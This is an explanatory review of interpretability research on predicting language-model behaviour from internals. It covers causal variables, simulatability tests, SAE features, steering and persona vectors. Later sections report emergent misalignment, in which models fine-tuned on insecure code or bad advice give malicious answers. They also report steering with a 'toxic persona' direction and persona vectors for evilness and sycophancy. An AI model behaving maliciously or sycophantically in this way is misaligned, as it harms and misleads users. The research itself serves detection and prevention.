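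The simplified keys seem to keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, which can be enough for some strings but not for others. After `( [ ]`, the bracket still open is `(`, at depth 1, which is also the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth. After `( [ { } ]`, the bracket still open is again `(`, but the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth is `{`, at depth 3, so a head that could only tell odd depths from even ones would pick the wrong bracket.

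In another simplification, Friedman and colleagues gave all the attention to the single best-matching position instead of letting the head spread it. This version matched the original on familiar and new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings, so it made the opposite mistake of overestimating how well the network generalises. On those strings, the original sometimes finds the right position but also attends to others, and the simplification removes that flaw.

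Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer networks trained on Java functions. Simplified heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text. Simplifying one head that seems to help copy earlier names left 75% of predictions for repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in another language. All these networks were small. The researchers also simplified only one head at a time, and simplifying a whole circuit could widen the gap.

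### Checking whether an answer came through the right variable

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked the more practical question of whether a language model will answer a new kind of prompt correctly. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks and changed the input to each in two ways.

| Task | What the model has to do | Changes to the input |
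|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Give the name that appears only once | Chinese names; a question about a story |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two bounds | A different currency sign; typing errors |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Another language in the template; worked examples from a single country |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | "Alfa" and "Bravo" for A and B; a distracting extra option |
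| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter | Longer passages; a reworded question |

The researchers chose these changes because they lowered accuracy, although none of them should matter to a system that solves the task properly. The story version of the indirect-object task cut accuracy from 98% to 71%. Longer Harry Potter passages cut it only from 97% to 96%.

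Earlier research had proposed a mechanism for each task. Huang and colleagues consider the mechanisms for indirect objects and PriceTag clearly known, and the other three only partly known. Their first method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether an answer came through the same internal variable that produces correct answers on familiar prompts. In RAVEL, this variable is the country:

1. The researchers collect familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. With distributed alignment search, they find the directions that hold the country. These are in layers 13 and 14, at the last token of the city's name.
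2. They run the model on the new prompt and record its answer and its activation along those directions.
3. They run $k$ familiar prompts, replacing only the part of the activation that holds the country with the value from the new prompt.
4. They count how often the familiar prompts now give the same answer as the new prompt.

If $y_{\text{new}}$ is the answer to the new prompt and $y_i$ is the answer to familiar prompt $i$ after the swap, then

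$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[y_i = y_{\text{new}}].$$

A high score predicts a correct answer. Each familiar prompt provides a different background $B$, so the average estimates how strongly the variable $V$ determines the answer $Y$ by itself:

$$P(Y\mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\big[P(Y\mid V,B)\big].$$

Suppose a new prompt gives two examples of cities in Suriname and then asks about Osaka. The score is high if the model answers "Japan" and also says "Japan" when its country variable from this prompt is inserted into familiar prompts about Lima and Cairo. If the model answers "Suriname" because it copied the examples, the variable may still hold Japan. Inserting it into the familiar prompts then produces "Japan", which does not match the model's answer to the new prompt, so the score is low and correctly predicts an error.

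Other tasks need a small adjustment. In the indirect-object task, the variable records whether the correct name comes first or second. If the model answers the new prompt with the first name, the swap should make it answer each familiar prompt with that prompt's own first name. PriceTag has two variables, one for each bound, and the researchers check both.

The method doesn't require a correct answer for the new prompt or examples of wrong answers. But if the model looks up the wrong country and then outputs it, the familiar prompts will produce the same mistake and the score will be high despite the error.

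Value probing, the researchers' second method, avoids the $k$ extra runs. It uses the same directions but trains a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value, such as which country it holds. On a new prompt $x$, the score is the probability of the most likely value,

$$\text{score} = \max_v \tau_v(x),$$

where $\tau_v(x)$ is the classifier's probability for value $v$. If the classifier gives Japan 0.97, the method predicts a correct answer. If it gives Japan 0.45 and China 0.40, the activation lies near the border between two values, and the method predicts an error. An ordinary correctness probe works differently, because it learns directly from examples of right and wrong answers.

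### How the predictions held up

Huang and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary probes and with confidence scores based on the probabilities the model gives its own answer. They scored each method by AUC-ROC on equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

On familiar prompts, ordinary probes often did very well. A probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.955 on PriceTag, against 0.907 for counterfactual simulation and 0.804 for the best confidence score. But when the currency sign changed, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.856. The probe had apparently learned patterns that correlated with correct answers only in the familiar format.

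The table shows the best version of each method for six of the ten changes. "Causal probe" is an ordinary correctness probe applied to the directions that hold the causal variable.

| Change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Causal probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
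| RAVEL, template language | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting option | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded question | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten changed settings. Value probing was less reliable, scoring 0.870 on PriceTag with typing errors but only 0.611 on indirect objects with Chinese names.

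Counterfactual simulation had less of an advantage where researchers knew less about the mechanism. On familiar MMLU questions, it scored 0.785, below the 0.810 of a plain confidence score. Huang and colleagues think this is because questions on law and algebra share little except the multiple-choice format, so the causal model describes only how Llama picks an option, not how it works out the answer. On familiar Harry Potter prompts, the last-token probe scored 0.940 and counterfactual simulation 0.919. The causal variable for these two tasks is at the last token of the prompt, which would explain why the causal and ordinary probes score so similarly in the last two rows of the table.

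In a further test on RAVEL, the researchers varied the size of the change by putting two examples from one country before each question and repeating the test with different countries. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model's accuracy barely fell, and confidence and counterfactual simulation predicted errors about equally well (0.933 and 0.932). Examples from Suriname reduced accuracy from 90% to 72%, and the score for confidence dropped to 0.739 while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. Confidence takes less work to compute and may be good enough when the change is mild.

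These scores are easier to achieve than they may sound. Every method uses the model's activations or output on the new prompt, so it predicts whether the answer is right, not what the answer will be. The test also has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, unlike normal use. On PriceTag with the new currency sign, for example, only 9% of answers are wrong, so a larger share of a predictor's warnings would be false alarms.

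### Forecasting which rule a network has learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, predicted how networks would behave on new inputs without running them on those inputs. They trained 270 transformers, with one to three layers, to accept or reject strings of round brackets. In the training data, every accepted string was properly nested, and so had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while every rejected string had unequal numbers. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting.

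Strings such as `( ) ) (`, which have equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order, satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested the networks on 1,000 strings of this kind. All 270 networks had reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but 66 of them accepted all 1,000 new strings, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them.

Another 18 networks, all with a single layer, followed neither rule and judged the new strings by their first bracket. They cannot have done this on familiar strings, because it would have failed on half of the strings they had to reject. Li and colleagues suspect that this rule is left over from early training and that the networks suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. A description could have predicted these networks' behaviour almost perfectly on familiar strings and still missed the rule they used on new ones.

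To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at attention from the end of the string, where the network classifies the string. A string violates the nesting rule wherever there have been more closing than opening brackets so far. In `( ) ) (`, the running difference is 1, 0, −1, 0, so the third bracket is a violation. Some heads gave every violation more attention than any other position, or gave every violation less. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both violations and other positions. They predicted that a network with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on new strings.

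Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings, as forecast. The forecast's recall was 0.68, so it missed about a third of the networks that rejected most of the strings.

The researchers also fitted predictors on some networks, tested them on others and scored them by AUC-ROC. One baseline used only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small.

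| Predictor | Other networks chosen at random | Networks with an unseen combination of layers and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers and heads, weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar networks were available for comparison, knowing how a network was built and trained was more useful for predicting its behaviour than looking inside it. Attention was the better guide only for unfamiliar combinations, where predictions based on how the network was built and trained were little better than guessing.

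A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb. These were always the same word in training, but they differ in sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Li and colleagues predicted that a model would move the main clause's auxiliary if an attention head in an early layer attended strongly to it on sentences like those in training.

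This forecast had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. Fifty-nine of the 79 models had such a head, so these figures imply that about 53 models favoured the main auxiliary. The forecast from attention was right for about 72% of the models, only slightly better than the 67% from predicting that every model would favour the main auxiliary. One reason may be that the main auxiliary always came first in the familiar sentences, so a head that attends to whichever auxiliary comes first would pass the same test.

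### Predictors that do not cause the behaviour

Li and colleagues then tested whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. They made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any attention pattern, and repeated the test on new strings.

The effect of ablation depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Networks that had these heads on the new strings followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, so the heads probably help to apply it. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the last position is a violation, and otherwise attend to the other positions. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the ablation, so the heads worked against the rule even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it. Replacing attention with its average pattern, or ablating one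 head at a time, gave the same result. In the question experiment, ablating the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

These effects were hard to predict from performance on familiar inputs. The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar bracket strings by only 0.6% on average, and a network's drop on those strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its change on new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate for the ablation on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones. A small drop on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that the ablated component does not matter on other kinds of input.

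Huang and colleagues found that variables with a causal role were the most reliable predictors. This result seems to conflict with theirs, but the two studies predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict which of one model's answers are right, whereas Li and colleagues compare many networks and predict which rule each has learned. Across many networks, a head can predict a rule well if the same development in training produces both.

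Suppose some networks learn to track nesting depth, which adds 3 to their score for rejecting a badly nested string but also produces a sign-matching head that subtracts 1. These networks score 2, and networks that do not track depth score 0. The head's presence then predicts rejection perfectly, even though removing the head raises the score from 2 to 3. Li and colleagues mention side effects of this kind and malfunctions on new strings as possible explanations for sign-matching heads.

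A non-causal predictor's link to the behaviour may break when conditions change. The score for hierarchical heads fell from 0.85 to 0.73 on unseen combinations of layers and weight decay, and the PriceTag probe's performance fell far more when the currency sign changed. This is less likely for a variable that the model needs for its answer, but such a variable can still predict poorly. Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers had strong effects on the answer but predicted errors poorly. They think the model computes these activations easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

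Li and colleagues connect their results to a dispute in the philosophy of science, in which they take the instrumentalist side. Realists hold that the quarks and forces in scientific theories exist, while instrumentalists hold that a theory aims to predict what people can observe and that its concepts need not correspond to anything real. Li and colleagues treat hierarchical structure as part of a useful model of the network, and are satisfied if its traces allow good predictions.

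A realist could point to the country variable in Llama, which predicts errors on changed prompts and changes the answer when researchers swap it. The simplest explanation is that the model really uses such a variable. Sign-matching heads show that prediction alone does not justify this conclusion, though a realist could still take these heads as evidence of something else real, such as tracking nesting depth.

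Sign-matching heads are useful for choosing between networks whichever side of the disagreement is right. The disagreement matters more to someone who wants to change a network, because an engineer who strengthened these heads to promote the nesting rule would probably weaken the rule instead.

### Readers who can predict without the explanation

Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues used fixed procedures to turn internal measurements into predictions. When an explanation is in words, a person or a language model has to read it and make the prediction. Simulatability is how well the explanation helps that reader predict a model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test simulatability. In forward simulation, the reader gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader gets an input, its output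 and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. Huang and colleagues use the same name for a different method, which swaps activations.

The reader may already be able to make the prediction without help. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore has people and language models predict a model's answers before and after they see its explanation, and measures the improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the most that was possible:

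$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the reader's accuracy with or without the explanation. If it rises from 80% to 84%, the normalised gain is 20%.

Mayne and colleagues applied this to 18 models' explanations of their own answers. In one task, the reader learns how a model diagnosed one patient and predicts its diagnosis for a similar one. The normalised gains ranged from 11% to 37%. As an extra control, they also tested explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other models were stronger, which suggests that the gain came partly from information about the particular model. Between 5% and 15% of the models' explanations of their own answers led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction. These explanations are not feature-level descriptions, but tests of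 both need the same controls.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, show what can go wrong when a language model reads the explanations. They asked language models to predict how small text classifiers would label emotions, news or professions. The explanations included concepts extracted from the classifiers' activations, some with a sparse autoencoder.

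The test used equal numbers of texts that the classifier had labelled correctly and incorrectly, so a reader who always gave the true label would score 0.5. On several datasets, readers given only the task description and class names scored above 0.7, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed scores only slightly, and the content of the explanations sometimes seemed not to matter. For one classifier of medical professions, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while a sparse autoencoder produced "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods scored 0.712. Poché and colleagues conclude that the readers probably relied mainly on their own knowledge of the task, though these results do not prove that they ignored the explanations.

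An earlier remedy was to rename the classes "Class_1", "Class_2" and so on, so that readers could not just classify the text themselves. But an explanation can reveal the original names. To show this, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that attaches the concept "surgeon" to whichever class stands for surgeons. This explanation contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it beat every real concept method.

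Tests with language models as readers therefore need at least two controls. The same reader should also attempt the predictions without the explanation, and a test that hides the class names should include a control explanation that gives only those names. Poché and colleagues also recommend including many of the classifier's errors, using several readers, and choosing tasks that readers cannot easily solve themselves. Their readers had at most 15 billion weights and did not reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

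### Tests on larger models in 2026

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, studied 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The models solved sums in digits well, with a median accuracy of 87.4%. When the same sums appeared in words, accuracy fell to 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

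For each model, the researchers estimated which MLP neurons contributed most to its answers in digits, and took the top 1% as the numeric circuit. They built circuits for the other formats the same way. On average, the circuit for English words shared about a quarter of its neurons with the numeric circuit, compared with about one in seven for Spanish and one in eight for Italian. Two random sets of that size would share one in a hundred. Models with more overlap in English tended to be more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75 across the 13 models).

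Use of the numeric circuit also helped predict which individual problems a model would solve. A model's answer in words was almost always wrong if it hardly used the circuit, and more likely to be right, though still uncertain, if it did. Failure is easier to predict partly because it is so common. In Italian, always predicting a wrong answer would be about 93% accurate for a typical model.

On Llama 3.1 8B, de Varda and colleagues compared the circuit with other predictors of a correct answer. It matched or beat two trained probes without needing labelled examples. But the model's uncertainty about its next token, measured by entropy, was often a better predictor. The circuit accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness in English and 5.3% in Spanish, against 11.9% and 20.4% for entropy. Circuit use still added information that the other measures lacked. The researchers do not know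 what calculation the shared neurons perform, so they cannot yet explain why circuit use predicts correctness.

Results on harder mathematics have so far been weaker. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) announced a competition on olympiad problems. Entrants must predict whether a model that has solved a problem will also solve altered versions of it, for instance with different numbers. In trials on a reasoning model with eight billion weights, a probe was 58% accurate and a method based on the model's uncertainty was 69% accurate, with margins of 7.5 and 10 points. Guessing would give 50%, so the probe's lead over guessing is small given these margins.

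In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that arose without special training. An AI agent searched the responses of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 8B for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In 26 of 30 responses to one prompt, Gemma misstated the range of numbers a short program could return. When the agent renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

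Another AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. It could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. One listed the most active sparse autoencoder features with their descriptions, another answered questions about the activations, and the third described them in free text. None of the tools made the predictions better than those based on the conversation alone. The result was the same when models from two other companies made the predictions, and after another model spent a night trying to improve the instructions. In earlier tests, similar tools had helped agents uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

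The tools changed some predictions, but the helpful and misleading changes cancelled out. Their output usually included both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour being predicted, but almost never contained a statement that one caused the other. For the tool that describes activations in free text, an automated judge found such a statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

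Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not change them, because a predictor that could change them might simply run the experiment it was supposed to predict. That rule excludes methods like the counterfactual simulation of Huang and colleagues. Their method also starts from a causal link that researchers have already tested, and nobody has identified such a link for most behaviour in ordinary conversations.

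## Predicting the effects of steering and further training

Karvonen and colleagues did not let their predictors change a model's activations, because that could have amounted to running the experiment. But someone who wants to control a model needs to predict the effects of changing it, whether by strengthening one of its features or by training it on new examples.

Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction $v$ to the activations while the model runs:

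$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. With $h = (1, 2)$, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\alpha = 5$, the steered activation is $(4, 6)$. Suppose the later layers compute the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" as $h_1 - 0.5h_2$. Steering raises this gap from 0 to 1 and the probability of "yes" from 50% to 73%. The gap rises by 1 on every other input too, but the answer may not change. If the gap starts at −4, the probability of "yes" rises only from 2% to 5%.

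Later layers are not usually this simple, so steering can have opposite effects on different inputs. Suppose the gap is $2 - |h_1 - 3|$, which a network can compute with two ReLU neurons. If $h_1$ starts at 1, a steering vector that adds 3 to it raises the gap from 0 to 1, making "yes" more likely. If $h_1$ starts at 3, the same vector lowers the gap from 2 to −1, changing the answer from "yes" to "no".

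### What activates a feature and what it does

A description of when a feature is active may not predict the effect of steering with it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) points out that an SAE's encoder determines when a feature is active, while its decoder determines what the feature adds to the residual stream, and the two can have different meanings.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They built an AI agent that describes which text activates a feature and which tokens become more likely when the feature is strengthened, then tests and revises both descriptions. The agent studied 250 features of Gemma 2 2B, and both descriptions passed the tests for 215 of them. For 70.7% of those 215 features, the two descriptions had different meanings.

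| Relation | Share | Example: active on | Example: promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No clear connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related words | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The exact share depends on what counts as the same meaning, which the researchers judged with help from a language model. Some of the related pairs are also easy to guess. Anyone who knows a feature is active on trucks might expect it to promote "freight", but it would be much harder to guess that a feature active on "alone" promotes "horrible" and "disgusting".

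Liu and Deng predicted some output effects from the weights alone. They multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the matrix that produces the logits to get a list of the tokens the feature directly promotes. They then ablated features with a coherent list on the text that activated each one most. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, this changed the logit of the feature's top token more than ablating a comparable feature without a coherent list. However, only about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 had a coherent list. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was close to zero in the first layers and over half in the last. Early features may mainly affect the output through later features, which a list of tokens does not show.

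### Using a feature's connections to predict its effects

Goel, Kauvar and Turner studied those later features in the same May 2026 collection of Anthropic notes as Ayonrinde and Lindsey. In one example, two features are both active on the word "green" and both promote it. When the model has to name the colour of grass, suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

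The second feature connects to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. Suppressing it changes the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The feature therefore affects the output, but only on some prompts.

To test whether connections help with prediction, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features affected the model's response to a given prompt. They listed the later features to which each candidate connects most strongly, giving more weight to features that are often active together. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the candidates from most to least likely to have the effect. If the right feature has rank $r$ among $n$ candidates, the score is

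$$\frac{r-1}{n-1},$$

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, a score of 0.355 means that the right feature ranks 2.4 on average, compared with 3 for guessing. The connections help, but the prediction is still poor, and ten groups is a small sample. The test was also deliberately hard, because each group contained only features that look alike.

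### When correlations predict the effect of steering

Researchers often steer with the features that are most active when a behaviour occurs. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example of how this can fail. In their example, an activation has two coordinates that are always equal on natural text, and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate still correlates perfectly with the output, so a regression on it predicts that adding 1 to it will raise the output by 1, but doing so has no effect.

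Tests on natural text cannot detect this problem, because the two coordinates always change together there. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if steering moves activations in a direction in which they do not vary on the observed prompts, data from those prompts cannot determine the size or even the sign of the effect. In their tests of features from four language models, a small push along a feature's direction typically had only 3% to 5% of the effect implied by a regression on the feature's activity.

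Correlations did much better in Anthropic's study of emotion concepts. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed directions that also vary a lot in neutral text. This gave a direction for each emotion concept, such as "blissful" or "hostile". They stress that these directions do not imply that the model feels anything.

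They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, such as formatting data or helping someone commit fraud. They used its choices to calculate an Elo rating for each activity, as in chess. The "blissful" direction was more active on activities the model preferred (a correlation of 0.71), and the "hostile" direction was more active on those it avoided (−0.74).

Next, they steered the model with 35 of these directions while it read the names of half the activities. The "blissful" direction raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these changes would move an activity's chance of being chosen over a previously equal rival from 50% to 77% and 15%, respectively. Across the 35 directions, the original correlation with preference was a good predictor of the average effect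 of steering (r = 0.85).

This is consistent with Guo and colleagues, who show only that correlations can fail to predict interventions. The emotion study also had an easier target, because it averaged over many choices and measured success by correlation. A correlation of 0.85 requires only that the effects be roughly proportional to the predictions, so it doesn't show that anyone can calculate their size in advance. Much of the result may also come from a single distinction between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, in which case the 35 directions are not 35 independent tests.

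### Persona vectors

Directions like these can also help predict what a model will learn from new training data. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as "evil" or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It uses this to obtain responses with and without the trait, then subtracts the average activations:

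$$v = \bar a_{\text{with trait}} - \bar a_{\text{without trait}}.$$

To predict the effect of a training example, the researcher compares the response in the training data, $y$, with the response that the model gives before training, $y'$. For a prompt $x$, the score is

$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big].$$

Suppose $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the average activations are $(4, 6)$ for the training response and $(1, 2)$ for the model's own response. The difference is $(3, 4)$, so the score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and training on this example should strengthen the trait. If the model's response is already similar to the training response, the score is near zero because the model has little left to learn from the example.

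Chen and colleagues showed that such scores can identify data that will bring out a trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this independently in *Concept Influence*. They used four data sets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained something bad, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. They scored the examples with several methods, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones, trained models on the rest and measured how "evil" or sycophantic the models became.

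The persona-vector score worked well when the bad examples were similar to the test questions, as with medical advice and extreme opinions. In these cases, it beat influence functions, a slower method that uses gradients to estimate how each example changes the model. It was less reliable for data with school mathematics mistakes, which have little obvious connection to being evil. Kowal and colleagues' method, which combines the trait direction with gradients, did best overall but took about eight times as long as the persona-vector score.

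Training a model on all of a real data set of conversations raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training only on the 5% of the data rated safest by a simplified persona-vector score, which leaves out the model's own response, gave an "evil" score of 0.8 and the same ability to follow instructions as training on the full data set.

Persona vectors may also help predict how widely a learned behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) analysed 120 models fine-tuned with different system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. Before training, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their usual state. The larger the distance, the more closely the behaviour the model later learned was tied to that prompt.

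### A forecast that uses no features

A useful baseline is to predict behaviour from behaviour. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one topic, such as medicine, and tested them on others, such as home repairs. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of bad answers on the training topic and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another topic, then approximately

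$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. With $a = -0.5$ and $b = 0.8$, for example, a rate of 50% on the training topic predicts 31% on the other topic, and a rate of 84% predicts 62%.

When fitted to four models and used on the fifth, the line typically explained 94% of the variation in sycophancy and 67% in unsafe answers. This method needs a trained model whose behaviour has already been measured, while a persona vector can give a forecast before training. But if the trained model is available, a prediction from its features should have to beat this simple line.

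This pattern does not hold for every kind of training. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers, unsafe behaviour usually spread less to other topics than when they trained only the first three. Which layers they trained made little difference to the spread of sycophancy.

### OpenAI's persona features

Models trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause in GPT-4o. Unlike Chen and colleagues, who chose a trait in advance, they compared the activity of 2.1 million SAE features before and after training on bad code or advice. They then steered with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.

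Ten features had a particularly strong effect on misbehaviour. The most effective, the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it reduced such answers in the misaligned models. The change in its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models examined from the aligned ones.

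The feature sometimes became more active before the model gave misaligned answers. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature's activity had risen substantially, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was bad. A rise in the feature's activity was therefore good evidence that more bad data would cause misalignment, but it predicted the model's current test score poorly.

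Wang and colleagues say their case was relatively easy because they already knew which misbehaviour to look for and had prompts that produced it. A single feature also does not predict what form the misbehaviour takes. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. None of the misaligned models behaved exactly like GPT-4o steered with a single feature.

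*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found features similar to GPT-4o's in four open models. Steering aligned models with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and suppressing such features in misaligned models brought them almost back to normal.

Steering during training can have the opposite effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment from other recent work in which researchers steered a model away from a persona direction while training it. Broad misalignment rose from about 24% to 51%, whereas steering by the same amount in a random direction lowered it.

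This is probably because training compensates for the steering. Suppose fitting the training data requires a strength of 3 along the persona direction. If steering subtracts 2 during training, the weights have to learn to produce 5, and the model still produces 5 when the steering stops. If steering adds 2 instead, the weights learn to produce only 1. Someone who knows how steering along a direction affects a finished model could therefore predict the wrong sign for the effect of steering during training.

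### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting a model is an easier way to change its behaviour than steering it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the original instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0.

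They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. The table gives averages over both models and two layers of each.

| Method | Detection (AUC-ROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
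| SAE feature chosen by its activity on labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Detection performance did not predict steering performance well. Choosing SAE features by their activity on labelled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The probe, one of the best detectors, was the worst method in the table for steering. Stronger steering always made the model worse at following its instructions.

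Part of the SAEs' poor result came from bad labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the closest matches between features and tags, such as "baseball". On several of the sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters and had averaged 0.615 in AxBench, but prompting still did better.

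Surprisingly, the new labels worked almost as well when Jørgensen and Hansen chose them based only on when the features were active. This may be because the labels concern broad topics. A feature that is active throughout discussions of baseball probably also promotes words about baseball, whereas a feature for one particular word may promote whatever usually follows it. The comparison also gives SAEs an advantage because AxBench started with a list of concepts and needed a feature for each, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features with the best matches.

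Descriptions of output effects can also help people choose features. Liu and colleagues used their descriptions to decide which of the 500 AxBench features for Gemma 2 2B to keep. This raised steering scores by 23%, averaged over different numbers of features kept. The average score without selection was only 0.14, so most of the features probably remained weak at steering.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method could not extract usable persona vectors for certain traits, though a vector from a related fine-tuned model sometimes worked. It concludes that persona vectors reflect what training has encouraged or suppressed more than they provide controls for adjusting traits. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the choice of layer also mattered when they steered Qwen2.5 14B towards unsafe answers. The middle layers worked best, and early or late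 layers often had little effect.

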